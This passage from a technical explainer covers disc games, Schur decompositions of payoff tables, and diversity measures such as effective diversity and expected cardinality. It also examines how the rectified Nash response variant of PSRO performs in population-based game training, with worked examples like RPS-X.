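where $\theta$ is the anticlockwise angle from $v$ to $w$. A strategy beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any opponent less than half a turn clockwise. For a given distance from the centre, it wins by most when the opponent is a quarter turn away. A strategy at the centre ties with everyone.

To build rock-paper-scissors, put rock at 0°, scissors at 120° and paper at 240° on a circle of radius 1. Each move beats the next one anticlockwise, and each win is worth sin 120° ≈ 0.87. On smaller circles, the wins are weaker:

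| Radius | Payoff of each win | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 93% |
| ½ | 0.22 | 61% |
| ¼ | 0.05 | 53% |

The equilibrium is one third of each move at every radius, because the average of the three points is always the centre. The smaller triangles lie inside the larger ones, so mixing strategies from a larger population can reproduce any strategy in a smaller one. For example, the rock at radius ½ has the same results as playing the outer rock two thirds of the time and the outer paper and scissors one sixth of the time each.

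This example in Balduzzi and colleagues' paper contains two errors that matter to anyone programming it, though neither affects the argument. The paper puts the three points at radius $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\varepsilon$ and lists their payoffs as $\varepsilon^2$, but at that radius the formula gives $\tfrac34\varepsilon^2\times 0.87\approx 0.65\,\varepsilon^2$. A payoff of $\varepsilon^2$ needs a radius of about $1.07\,\varepsilon$. The paper also writes the payoff both as a matrix product and as the formula above, but the two have opposite signs, so the direction of the cycle depends on which one is used.

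The functional gamescape of the disc game is the disc itself, so we can see how much of it a population is missing. An equilateral triangle with its corners on the edge covers 41 percent of the disc, and a regular pentagon with its corners on the edge covers 76 percent. Both shapes contain the centre, so both populations can play the equilibrium. But the triangular population's best answer to rock scores 0.87, while a strategy a quarter turn clockwise from rock would score 1.

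The same formula also describes a transitive game. If we represent each player by the point (rating, 1), the payoff is $v_1-w_1$, the difference between the ratings. The novice, club player and master then lie on a horizontal line above the centre, whereas rock, paper and scissors surround it.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves a general version of this contrast. A single cycle runs through all the strategies if the centre of the disc is inside the polygon they span, and there are no cycles if it is outside. The paper calls a game transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. This is weaker than the definition used by Balduzzi and colleagues, which also requires the margins to add up. Three points on the unit circle at 0°, 40° and 80° are transitive only in the weaker sense. The first beats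 the second by 0.64 and the second beats the third by 0.64, but the first beats the third by 0.98, which is less than the sum of 1.29. The gamescape of these three points is a triangle, so a game can have no cycles even if its gamescape is not a line.

### Turning any table into discs

Every antisymmetric payoff table is a sum of disc games. The Schur decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, finds them. It relies on eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the table merely rescales, and on eigenvalues, which are the scaling factors. For an antisymmetric table, the nonzero eigenvalues come in imaginary pairs, $+i\omega$ and $-i\omega$. The calculation runs as follows:

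1. Find the pair with the largest $\omega$ and one of its eigenvectors, which has complex entries.
2. Separate the eigenvector into its real and imaginary parts, and rescale each part to length 1.
3. Multiply both parts by $\sqrt{\omega}$. The two entries for a strategy are its coordinates in the first disc. If the wins come out as losses, swap the two coordinates.
4. Repeat with the next pair for the second disc, and so on until no pairs remain.

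RPS-X, the game in which X beats rock, paper and scissors by 0.4 each, gives two discs, with $\omega$ equal to 1.73 and 0.69:

| Strategy | First disc | Second disc |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | (1.07, 0) | (0, 0.48) |
| Scissors | (−0.54, 0.93) | (0, 0.48) |
| Paper | (−0.54, −0.93) | (0, 0.48) |
| X | (0, 0) | (0.83, 0) |

Adding the payoffs from the two discs gives the original payoff table. For example, rock's payoff against scissors is 1.07 × 0.93 ≈ 1 in the first disc and 0 in the second. X's payoff against rock is 0 in the first disc and 0.83 × 0.48 ≈ 0.4 in the second.

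*Principal Trade-off Analysis* (Strang, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) shows that keeping only the first few discs gives the approximation with the lowest squared error possible for that number of discs. The first disc of RPS-X accounts for 86 percent of the squared payoffs, but it shows X tying with every other strategy, when X is the best strategy in the game. The paper criticises earlier work for drawing only the first disc, because later discs can contain important trade-offs.

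The discs can still reveal structure that nobody described to the algorithm. When Strang and colleagues applied the method to the outcomes of Pokémon fights alone, it grouped the creatures by type and uncovered a rock-paper-scissors cycle. The axes have no fixed meaning, because rotating a disc leaves all its payoffs unchanged. Area is the reliable quantity, since the payoff between two strategies in a disc is twice the area of the triangle they form with the centre.

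Balduzzi and colleagues also tried t-SNE, a popular method for drawing complex data in two dimensions. The pictures changed substantially with the settings, and none showed the gamescape's structure more meaningfully.

### How many dimensions a gamescape has

The rank of a table is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the other remaining rows, with negative weights allowed. An antisymmetric table has an even rank, and each disc adds two to the rank, so the number of discs is half the rank. The gamescape has as many dimensions as the rank, or one fewer if the line, plane or higher-dimensional space it spans misses the origin.

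| Game | Strategies | Rank | Discs | Gamescape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 3 | 2 | 1 | Triangle |
| With a second scissors | 4 | 2 | 1 | Triangle |
| Novice, club player, master | 3 | 2 | 1 | Line segment |
| RPS-X | 4 | 4 | 2 | Tetrahedron |

The exact rank is almost useless with real match results because they contain noise. Balduzzi and colleagues generated artificial tables for 40 strategies and added a little random noise to each. Such noise almost always raises the rank to 40, but the first disc still showed the nearly transitive game as a line and the nearly cyclic one as a rough circle. A better measure is the number of discs whose $\omega$ is clearly larger than noise alone would produce.

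Like the cyclic share, the rank depends on whether the table contains log odds or win rates. For four players who follow the Elo formula exactly, each 2 log-odds units stronger than the next, the table of log odds has rank 2. The table of win rates has rank 4, although its second disc holds less than 1 percent of the squared payoffs. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, therefore look for the lowest rank of any table with the same winners and losers, whatever the margins. This lowest rank is 2 for a game without cycles. They also construct a game without cycles whose Schur decomposition consists of two cyclic discs, so a cycle in one disc need not be a cycle in the game.

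### Do long cycles need many dimensions?

Balduzzi and colleagues state that the length of the longest cycle in a game sets a minimum for the dimension of its gamescape. In their example, $n$ strategies form a cycle, and the rank is $n-1$ if $n$ is odd and $n-2$ if $n$ is even. This is correct when each strategy beats the next, loses to the previous one and ties with all the rest, but it is not true of cycles in general.

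Five evenly spaced points on the unit circle also form a cycle of five, but strategies that are not neighbours no longer tie:

| Version of the five-cycle | Against the next | Second | Third | Fourth | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-neighbours tie | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Points on the disc | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 | 2 |

A hundred evenly spaced points would form a cycle of a hundred strategies and still have rank 2, because each strategy needs only two coordinates. Bertrand and colleagues use this construction, with any number of points, as their standard example of a fully cyclic game.

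Something similar happens in a less artificial game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players choose again and again whether to cooperate. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) compared 800 strategies for this game and found that the first disc accounted for 90 percent of the variation in results. Seven labelled strategies, including "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, formed a single cycle within that disc.

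Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) show in *A Theory of Tournament Representations* that, assuming no ties, a pattern of wins fits in a single disc exactly when no strategy beats all three members of a three-way cycle or loses to all three. This is because the three strategies in a cycle must surround the centre, while the opponents that any strategy beats must all lie on one side of a line through the centre and those it loses to on the other. RPS-X violates this condition with only four strategies.

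A cycle's length therefore matters less than whether other strategies beat the whole cycle or lose to all of it. In a game shaped like a spinning top, strong players beat whole cycles of weaker ones, so a single disc cannot represent the game exactly. Rajkumar and colleagues also show that some patterns among $n$ strategies need a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$. The coded openings that Czarnecki and colleagues describe let a designer create any such pattern. This means that long games do contain gamescapes with very many dimensions, but not because their cycles are long.

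### Comparing two populations

In a cyclic game, it makes little sense to ask which single strategy is best, so Balduzzi and colleagues compare whole populations. Let $A$ be the table with the strategies of population $P$ as rows and those of population $Q$ as columns. The relative population performance is the average result when both sides mix their strategies as well as they can:

$$v(P,Q)=\max_{p}\min_{q}\;p^{\top}A\,q.$$

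There may be several equilibria, but they all give the same value. For rock-paper-scissors, the values are:

| Population | Against rock, paper and scissors | Against rock and paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock and paper | −⅓ | 0 | 1 |
| Rock, paper and scissors | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |

No column's values fall as the population grows, because a larger population can give its new members zero weight and play any mixture that the smaller one could. The same argument applies whenever one population's policy hull, the set of all mixtures of its strategies, contains another's. The population with the larger hull does at least as well against every opposing population, but it may do no better, as the last column shows.

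This guarantee applies to the strategies themselves, not to their rows in a particular table. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that a population with a larger gamescape can be weaker than one with a smaller gamescape.

Relative performance does not measure how well a population exploits an opponent who mixes badly. In the disc game, the triangles at radius 1 and radius ½ tie because both populations can play the centre. Yet against the inner rock, the outer paper scores 0.43 and the inner paper only 0.22.

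### Where the equilibria are

An equilibrium mixture of a payoff table never loses on average to any strategy in the table, so its point in the gamescape has no negative coordinates. The triangle for rock-paper-scissors has only one such point, its centre at (0, 0, 0). The equilibrium for the three rated players is the master's end of the line, (5, 3, 0), and the equilibrium for RPS-X is the corner for X, (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0).

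Different equilibria can correspond to the same point in the gamescape. If rock-paper-scissors has two copies of scissors, every way of dividing the equilibrium weight on scissors between them gives the centre of the triangle. The same happens with four strategies spaced at right angles around a disc. Using all four equally is an equilibrium, and so is using only two opposite ones equally, because both mixtures average to the centre.

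The equilibrium is easy to find in a game with a single disc. If the strategies surround the centre, any mixture that averages to the centre is an equilibrium. If they all lie on one side of the centre, the equilibrium is the strategy furthest clockwise, which beats the rest. With several discs, one picture is not enough to find the equilibrium. In the first disc of RPS-X, for example, both X and the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors are at the centre, but the even mixture loses to X by 0.4. It is safer to compute the equilibrium from the full table and then mark it on the picture.

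### Missing strategies and missing opponents

A single new strategy can change the shape of an empirical gamescape, just as it can change the cyclic share. Adding scissors to rock and paper turns a line segment into a triangle, and adding X turns the triangle into a tetrahedron whose equilibrium is at a new corner. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions about the game, the observed shape reveals little about the functional gamescape. They compare this to the exploration problem in reinforcement learning, where a learner cannot know the value of actions it has never tried. They suggest training new strategies against random mixtures of opponents, which would eventually uncover every missing dimension, but they don't estimate how long that would take.

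The shape also depends on the opponents in the columns. Against rock alone, a population of rock, paper and scissors scores 0, 1 and −1, so its gamescape is a line with rock in the middle. Adding paper as an opponent makes it a triangle. Yao and colleagues point out that strategies with identical rows may therefore be different. An even mixture of paper and scissors averages 0 against rock, just as rock does, but it averages ½ against paper, where rock scores −1. A trainer who tested the mixture only against rock and deleted it as a duplicate would lose a strategy that beats paper. Testing a seemingly redundant strategy against opponents from outside the table, such as strategies saved from other training runs, can help prevent this mistake.

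## Rewarding wins only: effective diversity and the rectified response

A training method meant to produce a varied population needs a way to measure how varied the population is. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed effective diversity, which counts only the wins that a population's best strategies score against one another, and designed a training method, the rectified Nash response, to increase it. Simply counting strategies would give credit for copies, and counting only those that play differently would still give credit to "agents that lose in new and surprising ways", because there are endlessly many ways to play badly.

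### Calculating effective diversity

The calculation starts with the equilibrium mixture $p$ of the population's payoff table $A$. Every negative entry in the table then becomes zero, and the remaining wins are added up, each weighted by how often the equilibrium produces that pairing:

$$d=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\max(0,A_{ij}).$$

If two players each draw a strategy from the equilibrium mixture, the effective diversity $d$ is the first player's average score when losses count as zero. In rock-paper-scissors, each of the nine pairings has probability 1/9. Three of them are wins for the first player, worth 1 each, so $d = 3/9 = 1/3$.

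| Population | Equilibrium | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 1/3 |
| With a second scissors | One third each for rock and paper, one sixth for each scissors | 1/3 |
| With a player who always loses | One third each for rock, paper and scissors | 1/3 |
| Novice, club player, master | Master always | 0 |
| RPS-X | X always | 0 |

The second scissors changes nothing because the two copies share the weight and wins that one scissors had before. The player who always loses has no weight in the equilibrium. In the last two rows, one strategy beats all the others, so in equilibrium it only plays itself and ties.

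Since one strategy's win is another's loss, $d$ is also half the average absolute payoff. With payoffs between −1 and 1, it stays below ½ however many strategies the population has. $d$ also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If the entries are win rates minus one half, a guaranteed win is worth only ½ and rock-paper-scissors scores 1/6, so $d$ is comparable only between populations measured on the same scale.

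When a table has several equilibria, the effective diversity can depend on which one the software returns. In the disc game, for example, four strategies can sit at right angles on the edge of the disc, so that each beats the next by 1 and ties with the one opposite. Mixing all four equally is an equilibrium and gives an effective diversity of ¼. Mixing only two opposite strategies is also an equilibrium, but it gives zero because those two tie. The formal definition in Balduzzi and colleagues' paper allows any equilibrium, while their explanation refers to the one with maximum entropy, which is the safer choice because it is unique.

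Even then, effective diversity does not always change with the gamescape. Suppose rock-paper-scissors gains a fourth strategy that plays rock half the time and paper half the time. The gamescape stays the same, because the new point is halfway along an edge. But the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives the new strategy 2/9 of the weight, taken from rock and paper, and its wins are narrower than theirs. Effective diversity falls from 0.33 to 0.25. In the disc game, the gamescape can grow while effective diversity stays the same. Three evenly spaced strategies on the edge cover 41 percent of the disc and score 0.29. Adding three more halfway between them raises the coverage to 83 percent, but the score is still 0.29.

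In RPS-X, rock, paper and scissors alone have an effective diversity of 1/3, and adding X, the best strategy in the game, reduces it to zero. That is reasonable for a measure of variety among the best strategies, but it matters most when choosing which strategy to add, because a rising score does not mean a stronger population. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* objects that strategies outside the equilibrium can also be useful as stepping stones to stronger ones, and proposes a different score, expected cardinality, to which every strategy in the table contributes.

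### The rectified response, step by step

The rectified Nash response, abbreviated PSRO$_{rN}$, is a version of PSRO that trains several strategies in each round:

1. Compute the equilibrium of the population's payoff table.
2. Copy every strategy that has positive weight in it.
3. Train each copy against the equilibrium strategies that the original beats or ties, in proportion to their weights.
4. Add the trained copies to the population and return to step 1.

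Balduzzi and colleagues summarise the idea as encouraging agents to "amplify their strengths and ignore their weaknesses". If one strategy beats all the others, the method copies only that strategy, and its only opponent is itself, so the method becomes a form of self-play. If every strategy has some weight in the equilibrium, a single round doubles the population. Ten doublings turn one strategy into 1,024, and at 500 matches per pair, filling the payoff table would take about 262 million matches.

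Step 3 follows the description in the paper's text, but the pseudocode in the same paper contains a different objective. Write $\phi(v,w)$ for the payoff of a new strategy $v$ against $w$, and $w_i$ for the original that $v$ started from. The two versions are:

$$\text{text: }\sum_{j:\,\phi(w_i,w_j)\ge 0}p_j\,\phi(v,w_j)\qquad\qquad\text{pseudocode: }\sum_j p_j\,\max\big(0,\phi(v,w_j)\big).$$

In the text version, the original strategy's results determine which opponents the new strategy faces, and the new strategy's score falls if it starts losing to them. In the pseudocode version, the new strategy faces every equilibrium strategy, losses don't lower its score, and the original is only a starting point. Most later papers, including the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, describe the text version.

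The text version is also easier to program. The pseudocode sets the average result against an opponent to zero if it is negative, which requires enough matches against each opponent to know that average. Setting each lost match to zero instead would change the training objective. For example, if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a learner that wins half its matches against an opponent and loses the other half has an average result of 0, but setting each loss to zero raises the average to ½.

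The pseudocode version is more closely linked to effective diversity. If we score every existing strategy by that objective and average the scores, weighted by the equilibrium, we get exactly $d$. In this sense, Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the method's objective is effective diversity. But the proof treats the equilibrium as fixed, and a new strategy can change it, as X does.

### Training on strengths or on weaknesses

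Plain PSRO stops growing once the equilibrium of its population is also an equilibrium of the full game. In the disc game, this happens as soon as the population's polygon contains the centre, because the central strategy ties with every other, so no response can beat it. A rock-paper-scissors triangle of radius ½ would therefore never grow, although its wins are much weaker than those of a triangle on the edge of the disc. The rectified response is meant to keep the population growing in such cases.

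Put rock at 0°, scissors at 120° and paper at 240°, all at radius ½. Against a fixed opponent, a strategy's payoff rises fastest in the direction a quarter turn clockwise from that opponent. When rock trains against scissors, which it beats, it moves in the direction of 30°, out of the triangle. When it trains against paper, which beats it, it moves in the direction of 150°, which runs along the triangle's edge towards scissors. Moving all three strategies by a distance of 0.25 gives these results:

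| | Radius | Payoff of each win | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| After training on strengths | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| After training on weaknesses | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

If rock also trains against a copy of itself, which it ties, it moves at −30° instead of 30°. That still takes it out of the triangle.

When PSRO trains on weaknesses, the gamescape of the whole population does not shrink, because PSRO keeps its old strategies. The new strategies add nothing to the gamescape, because every point between rock and scissors has the same results as a mixture of the two. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that training on weaknesses contracts the gamescape, but this is true only of the new triangle, which is smaller than the old one.

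The contrast also depends on training in small steps. A full best response depends only on the opponent, not on where the learner started. The best responses to scissors, paper and rock are on the edge of the disc at 30°, 150° and 270°. Each of the three strategies is an opponent exactly once, whether they train on their strengths or on their weaknesses, so both methods eventually produce the same three new strategies. The geometry therefore supports the rectified response only when training stops well short of a best response, as may often happen with neural networks in large games.

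Which opponents to prefer also depends on the population's purpose. In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) trained small populations whose members all learned simultaneously, and varied who trained against whom. They conclude that training mostly against stronger opponents makes a strategy less exploitable, while training mostly against weaker ones makes it better at exploiting others. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* notes that fixing weaknesses mattered more than amplifying strengths in AlphaStar's training.

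### The experiments of 2019

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the rectified response in two games about dividing limited resources. In Colonel Blotto, both players distribute 10 coins over 3 areas at the same time. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. Cycles are easy to find; for example, the division (4, 4, 2) beats (3, 3, 4), which beats (5, 2, 3), which beats (4, 4, 2). The experiment covered 1,000 games and used a reinforcement learning algorithm to train the responses.

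The other game, Differentiable Lotto, replaces the areas with nine customers at random points in a square. Each player places several servers on the same plane and divides one unit of mass among them. Customers favour nearer servers but don't choose only the nearest, so the payoff changes smoothly as a server moves and a learner can use its gradient. The servers' average distance from their common centre must be 1, which prevents a player from putting them all in one spot. This experiment covered 500 games.

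The rectified response competed with three other methods:

- self-play, which keeps only its latest strategy
- a response to an equal mixture of all strategies so far, which is closely related to fictitious play
- plain PSRO, which responds to the equilibrium

All four methods had the same computing budget, measured by the number of new responses each one computed. This is fairer than counting rounds, because the rectified response can train many strategies in one round. The budget excluded the matches needed to fill in the payoff tables, which Balduzzi and colleagues considered minor for populations this small. They compared methods in pairs using relative population performance.

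The rectified response beat all three alternatives in both games over a wide range of budgets. Plain PSRO and the response to an equal mixture performed about equally well, and self-play came last. But self-play was at a disadvantage because it entered the comparison with a single strategy. A self-play learner that cycles through strategies can end up with an exploitable one, even though its past strategies include the whole cycle. When the researchers kept all its past strategies as a population, self-play still came last in Lotto, by a smaller margin, but in Blotto it slightly outperformed both plain PSRO and the response to an equal mixture. Some of the advantage of population methods in Blotto therefore came from keeping old strategies rather than from choosing opponents more carefully.

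The researchers also drew each population's gamescape in Lotto in two dimensions, using the Schur decomposition, and tracked its area. All the methods increased the area, but only the rectified response did so in every round. This confirms that the method does what its designers intended. The result is weaker evidence of playing strength, because a population with a larger gamescape can still be easier to exploit, as Yao and colleagues proved. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) makes the same criticism of response diversity in general.

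Beating three other populations does not establish low exploitability either. Relative population performance can be cyclic, as it is for three populations that contain only rock, only paper and only scissors. This version of Blotto has only 66 ways to divide the coins, so calculating each population's exploitability exactly would have been feasible and more informative.

### A game in which the method misses the best strategy

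*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) introduced RPS-X to prove that the rectified response can fail to find an equilibrium. In this game, strategy X beats each of the other three strategies by 2/5.

Starting from rock, the rectified response adds paper and then scissors, just as plain PSRO does. The equilibrium then gives each of the three a weight of one third, and the next round begins by looking for an improvement on rock. These are the scores of the four candidates under plain PSRO and under the two versions of the rectified response:

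| Candidate | Plain PSRO | Text: only opponents that rock beats or ties | Pseudocode: all opponents, losses count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Paper | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| X | 2/5 | 4/15 | 2/5 |

Plain PSRO adds X, which solves the game. In the text version of the rectified method, rock trains only against rock and scissors, each with weight 1/3. X scores 2/5 against each, for a total of 2/5 × 2/3 = 4/15, while rock scores 1/3 from beating scissors. Rock is therefore the best response to these opponents. By symmetry, the same is true of paper and scissors against theirs, so the rectified method stops without adding anything, and its whole population loses to X. McAleer and colleagues rescale the two remaining weights to 1/2 each, which gives rock 1/2 and X 2/5 and leads to the same outcome.

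With the pseudocode's formula, X scores 2/5 and the others score 1/3, so a search through all four strategies does find X. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* repeats the counterexample but writes the algorithm with that formula, so the stated failure does not occur if the search covers every strategy.

A learner that improves in small steps could still get stuck. Suppose it starts at rock and gradually replaces rock with X. At first its score falls, because it loses more of its win over scissors than it gains against rock, and reducing its loss to paper doesn't raise the score. The score drops from 0.33 to 0.29 by the time the learner plays X five sevenths of the time, and exceeds its starting value only when X's share passes five sixths. Under plain PSRO, the score rises steadily from the first step, because smaller losses count as improvements.

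A small change to the game also makes the pseudocode version fail when it searches every strategy. If X wins by 0.3 instead of 0.4, it scores 0.3 against the even mixture, less than the 1/3 that rock, paper and scissors each score. Plain PSRO would still add X, since 0.3 is more than zero. McAleer and colleagues' general conclusion that the rectified response is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium therefore holds for both versions. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a new strategy always enlarges the gamescape if it beats the whole equilibrium mixture. A rectified response does not have to beat the whole mixture, and in RPS-X it only produces copies.

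Balduzzi and colleagues had themselves warned about a related weakness. If every strategy has a specific flaw, and exploiting that flaw doesn't help against any other strategy, the rectified response will keep finding these exploits and build up a large population of narrow specialists. Each new specialist enlarges the gamescape, so training appears to be going well by that measure. RPS-X with a payoff of 0.3 is a small example of the same preference for specialists. Rock beats one opponent in three by a large margin, while X beats all three by a small one, so Rock scores higher when losses count as zero.

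### Later tests

RPS-X was built to make the method fail, so it does not show how often the method would fail in other games. McAleer and colleagues also tested it on symmetric games with payoffs drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. In the main experiment, which used five of these games with 60 strategies each, the rectified response rarely came close to an equilibrium. The experiment used exact best responses, so weak reinforcement learning cannot explain the result. The method also never reached low exploitability in three runs of Leduc poker, a simplified poker game with a six-card deck.

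Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, had already found a similar problem in Kuhn poker. While plain PSRO's exploitability fell towards zero, that of the rectified response hardly changed. They traced the first rounds to find out why:

1. Both players start with a strategy that acts at random, and each trains a best response to the other's.
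2. Player 2's new strategy beats both of player 1's strategies. The only opponent that player 1 can beat is player 2's random strategy, so player 1 trains against it again and learns the same response as before.
3. Player 2 trains against the equilibrium mixture of player 1's two strategies and finds one more new strategy, which also beats everything player 1 has.
4. From then on, both players keep relearning strategies they already have.

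The run produced only five different strategies, two for player 1 and three for player 2. In this case, the method prevented the diversity it was meant to promote. Player 1 could have moved beyond its two strategies by training against an opponent that beat it, but the rule does not allow that.

Muller and colleagues caution that the rectified response was designed for symmetric games, and Kuhn poker is not symmetric. The player who acts first loses slightly on average even with perfect play, so training only against opponents it can beat or tie leaves that player without any strong opponents. Counting a result as a win if it is better than the player's average at equilibrium could remedy this. Garnelo and colleagues make this adjustment when they extend effective diversity to games that are not zero-sum. But the lack of symmetry cannot fully explain the failures, because McAleer and colleagues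 used symmetric random games and made Leduc poker symmetric by training strategies that could play from either seat.

Chance also affected the results in Kuhn poker. Muller and colleagues normally estimated each payoff from 100 hands. When they used only about ten, the rectified response occasionally did reach low exploitability. They suggest that errors in the payoff table can change the equilibrium, so that a player trains against a different mixture and escapes the loop. A successful run may therefore be partly due to noisy estimates, and repeating it with more matches per pair would be a useful check.

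Garnelo and colleagues applied the rectified rule to populations of four StarCraft II agents that trained at the same time, with no archive of old versions. They scored each population by its best member's win rate against a set of test opponents, and measured diversity by how much the two most similar members differed in the units they built.

| Training opponents | Best member's win rate | Diversity |
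|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the population | 47% | 39% |
| Rectified rule | 43% | 3% |
| Only oneself | 44% | 0% |

The differences in win rate are small, but the rectified rule produced almost as little variety as self-play. Garnelo and colleagues report that the population collapsed onto a single agent and could not recover. Balduzzi and colleagues had described this special case, in which one dominant strategy takes all the equilibrium weight and the method becomes self-play. In the simpler games that Garnelo and colleagues studied, variants of rock-paper-scissors and Blotto, populations with higher effective diversity did tend to perform better.

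Researchers still use the rectified response as a baseline. *Fusion-PSRO* (2024) combined it and several other versions of PSRO with a technique that builds new strategies by fusing old ones, and the technique lowered the exploitability of every version. Exploitability can therefore depend on how a new strategy is initialised as well as on the choice of opponents.

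## Measuring differences in results

Effective diversity uses only the equilibrium strategies' rows of the payoff table, but later measures use every row. These later measures assess response diversity, treating two strategies as different when their rows differ, regardless of what the strategies do during play.

### Counting strategies without counting copies

In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez-Nieves, Yang and colleagues score a population by the average number of strategies that a random process would pick from it. They call this score expected cardinality. The process is a determinantal point process, which Odile Macchi used in the 1970s to model particles that repel one another. It favours subsets whose members differ, and it never picks two copies of a strategy together. Although the title refers to behavioural diversity, the calculation uses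 only game results.

The probability of each subset is proportional to the squared volume of the box whose edges are the payoff rows of its members. For a single strategy, this is the squared length of its row. For two strategies, it is the squared area of the parallelogram between their rows, which is zero if the rows point the same way. The empty subset has a weight of 1. For rock, paper and scissors, each playing against the same three moves, the lottery looks like this:

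| Subset | Number of such subsets | Weight of each | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 1/16 |
| One strategy | 3 | 2 | 2/16 |
| Two strategies | 3 | 3 | 3/16 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery never picks all three because their rows lie in one plane and the box is therefore flat. The expected cardinality is 3 × 2/16 × 1 + 3 × 3/16 × 2 = 1.5.

### The formula and its limit

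A population of 50 strategies has about $10^{15}$ subsets, too many to list, but there is a shortcut. Write $M$ for the payoff table. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives the kernel, $L=MM^{\top}$, a table that compares every pair of rows. The diagonal contains the squared lengths of the rows. Each other entry is large and positive when two rows point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. For rock-paper-scissors, the kernel is

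$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of the kernel and $I$ is the identity matrix, then

$$\text{expected cardinality}=\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(I-(L+I)^{-1}\big)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{1+\lambda_i},$$

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The computing time grows with the cube of the population size, so a population twice as large takes about eight times as long.

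Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of all the rows along one direction. Rock-paper-scissors has eigenvalues of 3, 3 and 0, so its score is ¾ + ¾ + 0 = 1.5. A direction along which every row has zero length adds nothing to the score, and any other direction adds less than 1. The score is therefore below the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is the rank of the payoff table. Once a direction has a large eigenvalue, lengthening the rows along it adds little, whereas a row in a new direction can add almost 1.

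The rank itself would be a poor measure of diversity because it counts a tiny difference as much as a large one. Perez-Nieves and colleagues give the example of two strategies, one that plays rock 99 percent of the time and another that plays it 98 percent of the time, with both playing scissors otherwise. Adding the second strategy to the first doubles the rank from 1 to 2, but raises expected cardinality only from 0.66 to 0.79. Adding pure scissors instead would raise it to 1.25. However, an exact copy of the first strategy would raise it to 0.80, so the increase from the near-copy comes mostly from repeating the first strategy.

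The score also depends on the scale of the payoffs, even when the population stays the same. If the table contains win rates minus one half, every entry in rock-paper-scissors is half as large, the eigenvalues fall from 3 to ¾, and the score falls from 1.5 to about 0.86. Doubling the original payoffs raises the score to 1.85.

Rescaling every row to length 1 removes this problem. Perez-Nieves and colleagues state that the score can then be at most half the rank, but *Supplementary Material for A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample. Its rescaled rows have eigenvalues of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which give a score of 1.2, while half the rank is 1. The correct limit for $n$ rescaled rows of rank $r$ is $nr/(n+r)$, because the eigenvalues must add up to $n$ and the score is highest when the nonzero ones are equal. Rescaling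 also discards information, since a strategy that beats every opponent by the same narrow margin ends up with the same row as one that wins every match.

### Distance to the gamescape

Liu, Jia and colleagues measure only what a new strategy adds. They take its payoff row $a$ and find the nearest point in the existing gamescape. The score is the squared distance between the two:

$$D(a)=\min_{\beta}\;\lVert A^{\top}\beta-a\rVert^2,$$

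where $A$ is the existing payoff table and $\beta$ is a mixture of its rows. A copy scores zero, and so does any strategy whose results match those of a mixture. In a population of only rock and paper, the gamescape is a line segment with the midpoint (½, −½, 0). The row for scissors is (−1, 1, 0), so its nearest point is the midpoint and the squared distance is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

Finding the nearest point is an optimisation problem in its own right, and a training algorithm would have to solve it again every time the new strategy changed. Liu, Jia and colleagues therefore use a lower bound that they can calculate directly. Let $w$ be the list of weights, with negative ones allowed, that combines the $m$ stored rows into the closest match for $a$, choosing the smallest weights if several lists match equally well. Then

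$$D(a)\;\ge\;\frac{s\,(1-\textstyle\sum_i w_i)^2}{m}+\lVert a-A^{\top}w\rVert^2,$$

where $s$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel. The last term is the part of the new row that no combination of old rows can reproduce. The fraction is positive when the old rows can reproduce the new one only with weights that do not add up to 1, as the weights of a mixture must.

For scissors, the weights are −1 on rock and −1 on paper, which reproduce its row exactly, so the last term is zero. The weights add up to −2 and $s$ is 1, so the fraction is 3²/2 = 4.5. Here the bound equals the true squared distance.

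In other cases, the bound misses useful progress. Suppose the population consists of weak versions of rock, paper and scissors whose payoffs against the three ordinary moves are half the usual size, and training produces a full-strength rock. The new rock's squared distance from the gamescape is 0.5, but the bound is zero. Because the bound allows negative weights, it measures at most the distance to the plane containing the gamescape, and the new rock lies in that plane. Training guided by the bound alone would not reward strengthening an existing strategy.

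### Copies, losers and winners

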